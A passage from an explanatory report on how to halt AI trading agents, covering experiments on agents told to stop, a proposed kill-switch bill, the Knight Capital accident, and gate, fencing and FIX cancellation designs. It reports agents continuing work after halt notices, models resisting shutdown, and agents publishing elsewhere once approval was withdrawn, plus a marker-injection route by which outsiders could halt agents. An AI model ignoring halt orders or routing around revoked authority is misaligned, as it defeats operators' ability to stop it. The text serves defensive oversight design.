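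Munirathinam ran this 40 times with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and the agents never stopped. They issued about 2.5 more commands on average, which was essentially the rest of the job. In half of the runs, the notice came at the end of a command's output, and no agent mentioned it. In the other half, it came as a more prominent message in the conversation, and every agent acknowledged it, typically after finishing the work.

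In the same test, with the notice in the command output, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs (80%), while GPT-4o-mini again stopped in none. Without the notice, both models always completed the task, so Gemini was not simply finishing early.

The task may make the agents look worse than they are. It was short and read-only, and an agent that runs two more harmless commands before reporting the halt might just be finishing its work. A trading agent that ran two more commands, however, could place two more orders.

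Agents are more likely to comply when asked before they start work. In a separate test, Munirathinam's server showed agents a notice at login that automated access was prohibited. Agents running on four models withdrew in 66 of 80 runs, with rates from 55% for Gemini to 100% for GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4o-mini had never obeyed a request to stop, so an owner can't use a model's response to one kind of request to predict its response to the other, and would have to test both again after each change of model.

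Most of these models are old. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the strongest current models are several generations ahead. The two newer studies below cover related questions, but neither gives a running agent a plain order to halt.

In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) interrupted six models during long tasks on websites with user messages that added to the request, revised it or withdrew part of it. Even capable agents often kept acting on assumptions that the new message had made obsolete.

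*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents stop on their own when an earlier step has failed and they should not continue. OpenAI's current GPT-6 Astra model got this right in 23% of cases. When the instructions said that a justified stop counted as finishing the job, the figure rose to 79%. But the same instructions also led the model to make more false halts, and its accuracy when it should have continued fell from 82% to 67%. Even with permission to stop, 12 of the 13 agents tested were right less than half the time when they should have stopped. Other researchers have found that models sometimes resist being shut down.

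### Enforcing the stop

Munirathinam also tested a stop that did not depend on the model. A small program in the harness scanned each tool result for the halt signal and, on finding it, ended the agent's loop before the model could choose another action. This stopped all 120 runs across six models. When the same models only received a request to halt, they stopped in 28 of 120 runs, and Gemini accounted for 20 of those. The other five models, including the more recent Claude Sonnet 5, each stopped in at most 5 of 20 runs. The models took 195 further actions after the halt signal in the runs that relied on the request, and none in the enforced runs.

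The 120 out of 120 result is not very surprising, because a program that ends the loop when it detects a marker will do so every time unless it has a bug. The trial used simulated tools, so it mainly shows that the program worked with six real models and did not halt any of the 60 runs that had no signal. The comparison with the 28 is more informative, because it shows how much less reliably the agent halts when its owner leaves the decision to the model.

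With this design, anyone who can put the marker into a web page or file that the agent reads can halt the agent. An attacker could use this to leave a rival's hedge incomplete. A trading agent should therefore receive halt commands through an authenticated channel, separate from the text it is working on.

Ending the loop also doesn't stop actions that have already started. Khan generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents, each with one point where the run had to pause for human approval. Some had other actions scheduled in the same step as the pause, and all 577 of these ran during the pause, while none of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for later steps did. The pause took effect only from the next step, so the formula's "in flight" term should include everything in the current step.

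Builders who know about the problem can still get it wrong. Joshi's harness passed its test that no new tool or request starts after a stop, but failed the broader checklist item on making a stop apply everywhere. This is another reason to rely on a gate outside the harness.

### Who may order a halt

Several parties can stop a trading agent, and each sees something different.

- **The operator** knows what the agent is supposed to be doing, but may hesitate to interrupt a profitable strategy.
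- **Risk staff** have less reason to hesitate, though they may not know that an odd-looking trade is half of a hedge.
- **The broker** can refuse orders whatever state the agent is in, but sees only the part of the account that it holds.
- **The market** can stop trading in a share or disconnect a firm. It acts to protect the market as a whole, and may leave one owner's position open.
- **The model's developer** can cut off access to the model, usually without knowing what any particular agent has under way.
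- **A government** can order the developer to do so.

A sensible rule is to make stopping easy and restarting hard. Anyone who can see the harm should be able to stop one agent, but stopping all of a firm's agents should require more authority because a mistaken halt would do more damage. Axios describes a product from MuleSoft, owned by Salesforce, that can already halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's entire account.

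The authority to stop an agent and the technical means to do so are of little use without each other. Perez had two language models classify some 1,400 incidents of harm involving AI, and found no stop in about 80% of the 1,213 that remained after screening. Where a stop had been possible but nobody made one, the missing element was mostly technical for agentic systems, and mostly the legal or institutional power to act for informational, economic and societal harms. A badly run trading agent could fall into either group.

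Perez also describes how, on 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and Fable 5 did not return worldwide until 1 July. The department used an export-control power because the United States had no law specifically about stopping AI systems.

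The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require some AI companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off particular users or all of them, and shut the system down. It would apply to companies that offer others an AI system whose training used more than $100 million worth of computing, and that earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Rules setting out these requirements would follow within 90 days of the bill becoming law. Two members of Congress, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, introduced the bill on 23 July.

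The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after a "covered incident". Such incidents include unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage, interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, and a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. A company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. Defying it could cost up to $20 million a day.

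Rep. Ted Lieu's office (2026), in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, says the bill addresses the problems behind both the Commerce Department's order and the Hugging Face break-in. The claim about the break-in is doubtful because the bill excludes incidents during structured testing, and the break-in began in an internal OpenAI test of an unreleased model, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out. In late November the bill, now H.R. 9917, was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, after which its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

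The bill could cover the developer of the model a trading agent uses, but it would not cover someone who merely runs the agent. A developer under a shutdown order would have to notify operators and users "to the extent practicable". The department would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure, and whether to require the ability to move dependent work to a backup system. The bill would not require the developer to cancel or settle its customers' open orders. An agent's owner should therefore treat the loss of the model as sufficient reason to trigger a halt.

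## Suspending the agent's ability to act

A halt suspends the agent before cancelling its orders, since an agent that can still trade may replace each order as it is cancelled. In the worked example, the agent's target is 1,000 shares of X and its records show 400. If the halt program cancels the order for the other 600, the agent is still short of its target, so it sends a new one. Any program that trades towards a target would do the same, even if it isn't resisting the halt. If the agent takes 20 milliseconds to replace an order and the halt program takes 50 to find and cancel one, an order will be in the market about 70% of the time, and nobody can take a final count of the shares.

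The agent should also lose its power to trade before anyone investigates the fault, as the accident at Knight Capital shows.

### Knight Capital

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the American securities regulator, describes what happened on 1 August 2012. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings. Knight used a program called SMARS to route its customers' share orders to the markets, splitting them into smaller orders where necessary. In the last days of July, it installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth. That server still had Power Peg, an old function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on.

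Power Peg was supposed to stop sending orders once a customer's order was full. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted filled shares and didn't retest Power Peg afterwards. So when flagged orders reached the eighth server, it kept sending new orders to the market however many shares Knight had already bought or sold. The 4 million executions came from 212 customer orders and covered 154 stocks. Knight held $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold short $3.15 billion of others. It eventually lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute the orders continued.

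Senior staff noticed a large position building up in one account when the market opened. The account had a $2 million limit, but nothing connected that limit to the router. The technology team looked for the cause while the router was still trading. In one attempt at a fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, so flagged orders set off Power Peg on those servers too.

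Knight guessed wrong about which code was faulty and removed the latest change while its router was still connected to a live market. Removing the latest change is a sensible first response to a fault that appears just after a release. If Knight had disconnected the router first, the same mistake would have taken some time but lost no money.

The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned and no clear guidance for technology staff on when to disconnect a faulty system. The router normally handled at least 1% of all trading in listed American shares, and disconnecting it would also have stopped customers' legitimate orders. Few people would want to make that decision alone in the first few minutes, so the rule for when to disconnect has to be written beforehand. If the orders went out at a steady rate, stopping the router after five minutes would have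 prevented about eight-ninths of the executions.

### A gate with three settings

A simple gate either lets the agent's actions through or blocks them. A trading agent needs a third setting in between.

| Setting | New orders | Cancellations | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Allowed, within limits | Allowed | While the agent is running |
| Cancel-only | Refused | Allowed from the halt program | From the start of the halt until the market has confirmed every cancellation |
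| Closed | Refused | Refused | From then until a person authorises a trade or a restart |

Looking up prices, orders and holdings has no side effects, so the halt program should be able to do it in all three settings.

In the cancel-only setting, the halt program, not the agent, should send cancellations, because a faulty agent might cancel a stop-loss order or one half of a hedge. The gate also has to recognise new orders that look like cancellations, such as the "cancel-replace" message that many markets accept, which swaps a working order for one with a different price or quantity. If the gate lets this message through, the agent could turn an order for 100 shares into one for 10,000.

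Closing the gate completely, or revoking every credential at once, can prevent the halt program from cancelling orders. For example, if the agent and the halt program use the same login at the broker, revoking it leaves orders A, B and C working and no program able to cancel them. The same can happen at CME Group, the American futures exchange operator. After CME closes a firm's connection or blocks its network addresses, the firm's existing orders keep working unless it has arranged for disconnection to cancel them. Without that arrangement, according to CME Group's *Support from the CME Global Command Center (GCC)*, the firm has to use a separate cancellation tool or have a registered contact telephone the exchange.

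The halt program therefore needs its own credentials, issued before anything goes wrong. A halt immediately revokes the credentials of the agent and its sub-agents. The halt program can still cancel orders until the last confirmation arrives, and the gate closes only after that.

CME Group's *Enforcing Kill Switch* describes an exchange-run switch that blocks all new orders and cancels working ones for a single connection, a trading firm, or a clearing firm and everyone under it. While the switch is in force, the exchange also rejects the firm's own cancellations and requests for order status, according to CME Group's *Message Impact*. The switch doesn't cancel every order, though. According to CME Group's *Kill Switch*, it leaves orders in place when the market is closed or within 30 seconds of opening, and it never cancels mass quotes, which are bulk messages that set prices in many products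 at once. A firm that used the switch 20 seconds before the opening could be left with live orders that it can't cancel through its usual connection.

Cboe, another American exchange operator, uses a method much closer to cancel-only when its staff halt a futures product. Cboe's *Supervisory Halt Re-Opening Process* explains that the exchange rejects new orders and keeps existing ones, which customers can cancel during the halt. Cboe also has a kill switch for individual firms, which rejects new orders and can optionally cancel open ones. Only the exchange's trade desk can reset it, so it resembles a latch, but the block also ends when the system restarts for the next trading segment, according to Cboe's *Kill Switch Control*. If an owner relied on the kill switch alone, the agent could start trading again in the next session.

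### Why reduce-only has to wait

After the orders are cancelled, someone may want to shrink the position. Some trading systems have a reduce-only mode, which accepts only orders that bring a holding or a debt closer to zero. Even this mode can be unsafe at the start of a halt, when the position may not be known, because the gate needs the position to check whether an order would reduce it.

Suppose that order B has sold 1,500 shares of Y, so the account owes 1,500. The sub-agent, using its own credentials, has already bought back 1,000, but the gate's records don't include that purchase. The gate would pass an order to buy 1,500 as a reduction, and the account would end up with 1,000 unwanted shares. Even with correct records, if order B is still working, the halt program could buy back all 1,500 shares and the rest of order B could then sell another 1,000.

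Knight's staff could not have used reduce-only trading safely during those 45 minutes. The account where the new positions were accumulating also held positions from other sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones had come from. Their monitoring screen also fell behind when trading was heavy and showed inaccurate figures.

When a person authorises a trade, a fixed allowance such as "sell at most 400 X" is safer than a general reduce-only rule. The gate should count working orders against the allowance. Otherwise two orders to sell 400 shares could both pass, because each is within the limit on its own, and leave the account owing 400 shares.

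### What else has to stop

An agent's work can continue outside its process after that process has stopped. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a shutdown that appears to succeed. The controller receives confirmation that the task is cancelled, revokes the agent's token (a pass that gives access to a service), and sees that the process has exited. But the agent has already put a message in a queue, and a worker program on another computer picks it up and completes the action.

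The halt also has to reach every sub-agent, including any that other sub-agents started. Scheduled jobs are easier to miss because they can run after the agent has stopped. For example, a purchase the agent scheduled for 9:30 tomorrow can still go through. Webhooks, which are messages an outside service sends when something happens, such as a payment arriving, can also trigger actions after the agent has stopped.

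Automatic retries are especially dangerous in trading because nobody decides to send them. Order C in the worked example has no acknowledgement. Many software libraries resend an unacknowledged request after a few seconds, and that retry could reach the market after the halt program has checked for order C and found nothing.

Tokens can also keep working after the agent's process has stopped and after an attempt to revoke them. Some services check a token by verifying its digital signature and expiry date, without contacting the issuer. This is fast, but this check doesn't detect that the issuer has revoked the token. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) suggests making tokens expire after about five minutes, so that a halted agent fails to renew them. Each renewal adds some delay, which can grow with the length of the chain when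 agents delegate to other agents. Five minutes is also quite a long time in a market, where an agent that trades once every five seconds could make 60 more trades before its token expired.

A halt has fewer permissions to revoke if the agent loses each one when the work that needed it ends. *Lingering Authority* (2026) describes permissions that stay usable after that point. In its example, a coding agent gets temporary access to an additional file and loses it once that part of the task is complete. Similarly, a trading agent that needs to trade a third share for one hedge could get permission for that hedge alone.

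The halt program should also be able to report that it doesn't know whether everything has stopped. Zhu and Wang's procedure has three possible results: the agent's authority is gone, some of it is still live, or the evidence is insufficient. If an answer is still missing at the timeout, the procedure never counts that as success. Even when every component correctly reports that it has nothing left to do, a message may still be in transit between two queues, because the first reported that it was empty just after sending the message and the second just before receiving it.

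### Numbered permissions

Finding every leftover job is difficult, and a halt shouldn't depend on it. A technique called fencing lets the gate identify old work when it arrives. Each permission to act carries a number, and the gate keeps a counter for each agent. A halt raises the counter by one, and the gate then refuses any action whose permission has a lower number.

In the worked example, suppose the agent and its sub-agent both work under number 7. The halt raises the counter to 8 and gives the halt program a permission with that number. The automatic retry of order C arrives with a 7, so the gate refuses it. The next day, a person restarts the agent under number 8 and puts the gate back to normal. If the sub-agent had scheduled a purchase for 9:30, that job still carries a 7, so the gate refuses it too. A gate that relied only on its setting would have let the purchase through, because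 the setting was back to normal by then.

The following pseudocode combines the counter with the three settings. The lock makes the gate handle one halt or request at a time.

```
halt(agent):
    lock the gate:
        counter[agent] = counter[agent] + 1
        setting[agent] = CANCEL_ONLY
        save both to disk

request(sender, agent, number, action):
    lock the gate:
        if number < counter[agent]: refuse
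        if setting[agent] == CLOSED: refuse
        if setting[agent] == CANCEL_ONLY and
           not (sender == HALT_PROGRAM and action is a cancellation): refuse
        write the action to the log
        send it
```

Here "agent" means the agent whose authority the sender is using, so a sub-agent's requests count as its parent's. The gate must itself establish the sender's identity and number, because otherwise a faulty agent could claim to be the halt program. Lookups don't appear because they don't go through this check.

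Each job has to get its number when the agent creates it and keep that number through every retry. If the retry code looks up the current number each time it sends something, old jobs get a new number and the fence doesn't block them. The counter also has to be stored on disk, or the gate could lose its record of the halt when it crashes and restarts.

Zhu and Wang tested the basic idea with a separate worker process that scheduled an action, acknowledged a request to cancel it, and then tried to carry it out anyway. With cancellation alone, the late action went through in both runs. It also went through in the one run where they raised the counter but the receiving component did not check it. When the component did check the counter, it rejected the late action in both runs, and again in separate tests with a restart and with a process that had loaded the old counter. The results show that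 raising the counter does not stop a late action unless the receiving component checks it, but a handful of runs on one computer with simulated actions is weak evidence about reliability at a real broker.

The timing of the check also matters. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes an agent that reads an approval, prepares an action, and carries it out after the owner has withdrawn the approval. LangChain and OpenHands, two widely used toolkits for building agents, run approved actions without checking that the approval still stands. In tests with LangChain, 28 changes went through after losing their authorisation, and the model had no chance to react in between. A check at the moment of the change blocked all 28, and added less than a millisecond on average to operations that took about 50 milliseconds.

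For this reason, the pseudocode checks and sends under the same lock. A halt can't take effect between the check and the send, so whatever the gate has sent by the time the halt takes effect is already in the log. The halt program can use that log as its list of actions to follow up. A slow connection can delay the halt, so sending needs a short time limit.

Santos-Grueiro also tested agents that were publishing software. In 12 cases, the owner withdrew approval for the live system without telling the agents, and the service let none of them publish there. In 11 of them, the agents published to a test system instead, which they were allowed to do and which their instructions named as a fallback. But an agent with two brokerage accounts might similarly switch to the second when the first is halted, so the counter should cover everything the agent may do unless someone deliberately chooses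 a narrower halt.

A halt should sometimes stop only some of a sub-agent's jobs. If two agents share a sub-agent and only one of the two is halted, stopping the sub-agent would interrupt the other agent's legitimate work, but leaving it running would let the halted agent's jobs continue. Each job therefore has to record which agent's authority it uses. In Zhu and Wang's design, a halted agent's job can continue under the other agent's authority only if that authority is sufficient by itself and a fresh check approves the change.

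### Every path has to pass the gate

This works only if every action that can affect the outside world passes through the gate, a requirement security engineers call complete mediation. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) traces both this requirement and the rule that a system should refuse by default to Saltzer and Schroeder's classic list of security principles. In Tallam's design, an action goes ahead only if every applicable control explicitly allows it.

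The worked example breaks the condition because the sub-agent has its own credentials. If those let it log in to the broker directly, it could keep trading while the gate blocked every request from the main agent. The simplest remedy is to keep the broker's credentials only in the gate and give the agents numbered permissions that work only at the gate.

### How well agent frameworks stop

Most agent frameworks have controls that an owner might use to suspend an agent, including cancellation, time limits, and pauses in which the agent waits for a person's approval. Khan tested how reliably these controls work as software. The main tests used small workflows with fixed steps and no AI model, so the results describe the frameworks and not the behaviour of any model. Khan logged exactly when each action in the workflows took effect.

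Khan tested for four guarantees:

- While a run is waiting for approval, none of the actions it is meant to hold back takes effect.
- An action that a person has rejected never takes effect.
- Each action takes effect at most once, even if the run stops and resumes.
- After the caller has seen a cancellation or timeout, nothing more from that run takes effect.

The table gives the results for pauses, cancellations and timeouts. The third guarantee concerns restarting.

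| Framework | Other actions run during an approval pause | Action lands after cancellation | Action lands after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | Yes | No |
| CrewAI | Has no pause before an action | Yes | Caller has to wait past the deadline, and the action lands |

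The approval pause fails because frameworks often run several actions in parallel, and the pause stops only the one that needs approval. So in the LangGraph test described earlier, every other action in the same step still ran. Even a fast reviewer can't prevent this, because the other actions finish before the framework asks for a decision. In one demonstration, a web request reached its destination half a second before the scripted rejection.

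A hedged pair illustrates the danger. Suppose the owner of our trading agent requires approval for purchases of X but not for sales of Y, and the agent sends order A to buy X and order B to short Y in the same step. Order A waits for a person to approve it while order B goes to the market. If the person rejects order A, the account is short Y with nothing to offset it.

How often this happens depends on whether models request such actions together. Khan ran four models on three tasks that were likely to cause the problem, and an action escaped the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs, so that rate is a poor estimate for ordinary use. On τ-bench, other researchers' set of customer-service tasks, Khan found no cases out of 71 in which a model paired an action needing approval with a harmless lookup, although GPT-4o sometimes requested two or more consequential actions at once. When Khan gave GPT-4o jobs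 with two independent parts, such as deploying software and notifying the team, it did both at once in all 500 runs. Newer models may behave differently, but a trading agent has good reasons to send both halves of a hedge together.

Cancellation failed when the framework couldn't stop code that was already running. In Python, a framework can interrupt asynchronous code whenever that code is waiting for something, and three of the frameworks cancelled such code cleanly. If a tool instead makes a blocking request in a separate thread, the framework can stop waiting for the thread but can't stop the thread itself. The caller sees "cancelled", but the action still takes effect afterwards. In JavaScript, even asynchronous code ran to completion. Whether "cancel" works can therefore depend on how a tool is written, which the person pressing the button can't see.

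The timeout results show that frameworks can do better. OpenAI's framework doesn't let developers set a time limit on a tool it can't interrupt, so they discover the problem before the agent runs.

Developers who want more reliability often turn to Temporal, which records each completed step so that a long job can survive a crash. Khan ran the same tests on it. Like several agent frameworks, Temporal did not repeat completed actions after a restart. But a parallel action still took effect while approval was pending, actions still took effect after timeouts, and cancellation depended on heartbeats, as described earlier. Temporal's documentation doesn't guarantee otherwise, so Khan doesn't count these results as broken promises. Still, moving an agent to Temporal won't by itself provide a safe halt.

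By the time Khan's study appeared in July 2026, LangGraph's developers had added a partial fix for runs with a single approval request and, in January, closed three bugs in the handling of parallel requests. A request for a general barrier, which would hold back everything during a pause, was still open. The study's results apply to particular versions, such as LangGraph 1.2.7 and CrewAI 1.15.1, and later releases may have changed some of them. The tests don't need a model, so an owner can run them on whichever version the agent uses.

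### SoundGate and what it costs

Khan also built SoundGate, a small program that acts as a gate outside the agent framework. Each tool must get a release from SoundGate before acting. If an action needs approval, SoundGate holds it until a person decides. It blocks rejected actions, duplicates of actions it has already released, and new actions from a cancelled run. The framework may still run actions in the wrong order, but they can't take effect without a release.

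With SoundGate in place, no action escaped the pause in any of the 1,200 runs. SoundGate also blocked the other failures that Khan had found in the six frameworks. To check that it didn't obstruct legitimate work, Khan ran 20 customer-service tasks in which it approved every change automatically. It released all 20 changes, with a typical delay of about a millisecond each. The trial was small, but the delay is tiny compared with the seconds a model takes to choose an action.

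The delay depends mainly on whether the gate saves its records to disk. With records only in memory, a decision typically took 53 microseconds, including communication. Saving each decision to disk before answering took 7 to 11 milliseconds. The longer delay is worth it for an agent that takes several seconds to reason between trades, because the gate can then still enforce a halt after a crash. When Khan killed the gate in the middle of a run and restarted it, it still refused the cancelled work. The delay would be a bigger problem for a high-frequency trading program.

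Connecting SoundGate to a Python framework took 22 lines of code, plus a change to each tool. Finding all the tools is harder, because developers can forget one and a program that scans the code for missed tools won't catch every indirect call. Models can also call tools that don't exist, and Khan had to exclude 117 of 1,000 runs with Llama 3.3 for this reason. If a framework passes unknown tool names to a general-purpose tool that isn't connected to SoundGate, these calls can bypass the gate.

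Khan's strongest answer is to have the operating system block every network connection from the tools except the one to the gate. A forgotten tool then fails with an error on first use, which is annoying but much better than silently bypassing a halt. Actions that don't use the network, such as writing to a file that another program acts on, need separate restrictions. Khan tested both kinds of restriction only on Linux.

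SoundGate releases an action and relies on the tool to carry it out, which leaves a gap that matters for trading. If a tool freezes for ten seconds after receiving its release, a halt during that time won't stop it from acting when it resumes. A gate that sends the order itself, as in the pseudocode, avoids this, though neither design can recall an order that has already been sent. Actions with several stages also need a release for each stage. For example, a payment may involve reserving the money and then collecting it, and refusing the collection doesn't remove the reservation.

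Even a program this small can contain serious mistakes. During development, Khan's tests found a bug that could have released the same held action twice, and a mathematical check of the gate's logic then found another. These bugs are a good reason to resist adding features to the gate.

SoundGate is designed to fail closed, so a tool that can't reach it must refuse to act. The halt program then depends on the separate route for cancellations described earlier, and someone should test that route before it is needed.

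## Cancelling orders and confirming the cancellation

Once the gate is in its cancel-only setting, the halt program can start cancelling the agent's working orders. It can only ask the broker or market to cancel them, so each order can keep trading until the market acts on the request. Any trade made before then stands, and the cancellation covers only what is left of the order.

Many brokers and exchanges handle orders through FIX (Financial Information eXchange), a standard format for trading messages. FIX Trading Community's *Order State Changes* lays out the messages for dozens of situations, including a fill that occurs while a cancellation is pending. The table applies the messages for that situation, with invented times, to order A from the worked example, an order to buy 1,000 shares of X with 400 already filled.

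| Time | Event | Status | Filled | Still working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Halt program sends the cancel request | Partially Filled | 400 | 600 |
| 6 ms | Report of a fill of 100 | Partially Filled | 500 | 500 |
| 9 ms | Broker acknowledges the request | Pending Cancel | 500 | 500 |
| 11 ms | Report of a fill of 50 | Pending Cancel | 550 | 450 |
| 14 ms | Confirmed cancellation | Canceled | 550 | 0 |

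The cancel request and the report of the first 100 shares crossed in transit. Another 50 shares traded after the broker had acknowledged the request. The last message gives the filled quantity and shows no shares still open, so the halt program has to calculate the cancelled quantity itself: 1,000 − 550 = 450. If all 600 remaining shares had traded before the broker could cancel them, it would have refused the request as "too late to cancel".

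A program that writes off the 600 shares as soon as it sends the request will end up with a count that is 150 too low. In *Order State Change Matrices*, a discussion on the FIX forum, a developer describes software that made a similar mistake by marking an order "pending cancel" before the exchange had accepted the order. When the acceptance arrived, the developer didn't know which status to report. Another contributor points out that the exchange might still reject the cancellation, so the program should not change an order's status just because it has sent a request.

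### The states of an order

A halt program can track each order using eight states. "Sent" and "unknown" describe the program's information about the order, and the other six correspond to FIX statuses.

| State | How the order gets there | Can it still trade? |
|---|---|---|
| Sent | The agent's side sends a NewOrderSingle message | Yes, if it arrives |
| Accepted | An ExecutionReport arrives with status New | Yes |
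| Partly filled | An ExecutionReport arrives with status Partially Filled | Yes |
| Cancel pending | The halt program sends an OrderCancelRequest, and an ExecutionReport arrives with status Pending Cancel | Yes, if any quantity is left |
| Cancelled | An ExecutionReport arrives with status Canceled | No |
| Filled | An ExecutionReport arrives with status Filled | No |
| Rejected | An ExecutionReport arrives with status Rejected | No |
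| Unknown | No reply arrives in time, or the broker doesn't recognise the order | Possibly |

If the broker refuses a cancellation, it sends an OrderCancelReject, which also gives the order's current status. The order can then go from "cancel pending" back to "accepted" or "partly filled", or on to "filled". FIX Trading Community's *Business Area* (2023) defines the individual messages, including an OrderStatusRequest, which retrieves an order's current state without changing anything.

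The Pending Cancel status is easy to misread. Its definition states, in capital letters, that it "DOES NOT INDICATE THAT THE ORDER HAS BEEN CANCELED". It also takes precedence over every other status, so an order that fills completely while a cancellation is pending still shows as Pending Cancel. The halt program therefore has to read the order's quantities as well as its status.

"Done for Day" is more dangerous to misread. It means that the order won't trade again today. An order that expires at the close is then finished, but one that stays valid until cancelled can start trading again the next morning. A halt program that treats this status as final could leave such an order to resume trading with nobody watching it.

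Some brokers let a customer reopen a filled order by sending a cancel-replace message that increases its quantity. If the agent sent one just before the halt, an order marked "filled" may become active again, so the halt program should treat the message as an in-flight action and wait for its outcome.

The market can also correct a fill after confirming a cancellation. In one of the FIX examples, an order has 5,000 shares filled when the market cancels the rest. The market then withdraws that fill and reports one for 4,000 instead. The quantity in a confirmed cancellation can therefore change, which is one reason to reconcile afterwards.

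### Why silence proves nothing

Suppose the halt program sends the broker a request to cancel order B, the order to sell 2,500 shares of Y, and receives no reply. The request may have been lost, in which case B is still working. Or the reply may have been lost, whether it confirmed the cancellation or refused it because B had already filled. The reply may also just be slow. The halt program can't distinguish between these cases.

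Computer scientists call this the two generals problem. Two generals on opposite hills want to attack a city in the valley between them. They win only if they attack at the same time, and the enemy may capture any messenger who crosses the valley. The first general proposes an attack at dawn but won't attack without a reply. The second replies but can't tell whether the reply arrived, so the second general wants an answer too, and so on.

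No number of messages can guarantee that both generals attack together. If some exchange did, there would be a shortest one. Whoever sends its last message can't know whether it arrives, and so must attack either way. The other general must then attack even if that message never comes. The plan therefore works without the last message, so this wasn't the shortest exchange. The same reasoning removes every message in turn, until the generals would have to agree without communicating.

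The halt program has an easier task than the generals because the market's record determines what happened to the order, and the market doesn't need an acknowledgement from the program. A single reply is therefore enough. But no waiting time guarantees that a reply will come, so the program needs an "unknown" state until one does. Without it, the program would have to list B as either working or cancelled, and each could be wrong. Wrongly listing B as working could leave someone waiting for fills that will never come, while wrongly listing it as cancelled could lead someone to trade out of the position while B was still adding to it.

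In the example, the halt program waits one second and then requests B's status. The reply shows the order as cancelled with 500 shares filled, so the market cancelled the other 2,000. The agent's records still show no fills.

Asking the broker several times makes it more likely that an answer will get through. If each question and answer has a 10% chance of getting lost, and the losses are independent, five attempts will all fail only once in 100,000 times. But an outage at the broker would make all five attempts fail, so the halt program needs a second route to the broker, even if it is only a telephone number.

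### When the broker doesn't recognise the order

The agent sent order C, to buy 500 more shares of X, 20 milliseconds before the halt, and the broker had not yet acknowledged it. The halt program asks the broker to cancel the order, and the broker replies "unknown order" because the cancellation arrived first. Messages on a single FIX connection carry sequence numbers and the receiver handles them in order, but the halt program has its own connection, so nothing guarantees that the broker will handle its request after the agent's order.

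The form of the reply makes this dangerous, because a badly written program could treat it as a rejection of order C and cross C off the list. The reply carries the status "Rejected" and has "NONE" in the field for the broker's order number, as FIX Trading Community's *OrderCancelReject* specifies, but the broker has refused only the cancellation. Under the FIX rules, this refusal doesn't use up the order's identifier, so C can arrive a moment later and the broker can accept it as usual.

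The halt program should instead mark C as unknown and send the cancellation again. By the time the second cancellation arrives, C is in the market and hasn't traded, so the market confirms the cancellation of all 500 shares.

To find out about C, the halt program should send a status request, which can't create an order. Sending C again under the same identifier could place the order the program is trying to prevent. FIX lets a sender mark a message as a possible repeat. If the broker already has the order, it replies with the current state, and if it doesn't, it accepts the message as a new order. This suits a running agent that is still trying to place the order, but not a halt program.

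The connection software can cause the same accident by itself. When a FIX connection comes back after a break, each side can ask the other to resend the messages it missed. These may include a lost order from before the halt, which the software could resend without putting it through the gate's check again. FIX allows the sender to skip old messages when resending, so the designer should set the connection to skip orders while a halt is in force.

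If C never appears, the program must eventually stop asking about it, but a fixed number of failed attempts is weak evidence that the order is dead. It is better to wait until the broker has closed the connection that carried C, checked its own queues and confirmed that the order can no longer reach the market. Until then, anyone who trades the account should allow for the possibility that another 500 shares might trade.

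### The procedure step by step

1. **List the orders.** The halt program combines the broker's or market's list with the gate's log and the agent's records. A FIX message called OrderMassStatusRequest returns a separate report on every order that matches the chosen criteria. An order that appears only on the broker's list may belong to a sub-agent, and one that appears only in the log, like C, may still be on its way.
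2. **Send the cancellations.** Each request names the order it is meant to cancel and carries a new identifier of its own. If the agent had changed an order, the order's identifier changed too, so the request should use the latest one that the broker accepted. The broker's own order number often stays the same through such changes, which makes it worth logging.
3. **Wait for a final state.** The program records any fills that arrive in the meantime.
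4. **Query after a timeout.** If no final state arrives, the program marks the order as unknown and asks for its status. Where replies usually take 20 milliseconds, a timeout of one second is generous.
5. **Cancel again.** The program repeats the request if the order is still working or the broker doesn't recognise it.
6. **Escalate.** If the order has no final state by a deadline, a person contacts the broker, and the broker contacts the market if necessary.
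7. **List the orders again.** The procedure ends when the broker's list contains only orders that the owner chose to keep, such as a stop-loss order, and no order in the log is unknown.

Repeating a cancellation is safe because the request applies to one order and can cancel only what is left of it. If the first request worked, the broker refuses the second. Repeating a purchase under a new identifier is not safe, because the broker would treat it as a separate order and could fill both.

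When an exchange refuses a cancellation, the halt program should use the reason given to decide what to do next. Cboe's *Cancel Reject Message Fields* lists three reasons for its US stock markets: the request came too late, the order is unknown, or a cancellation or replacement is already pending. After "too late", the program should query the order's status, because the refusal doesn't include the filled quantity. After "already pending", it should wait and then query. A program that immediately retries after every refusal could send many pointless requests while the answer is already on its way.

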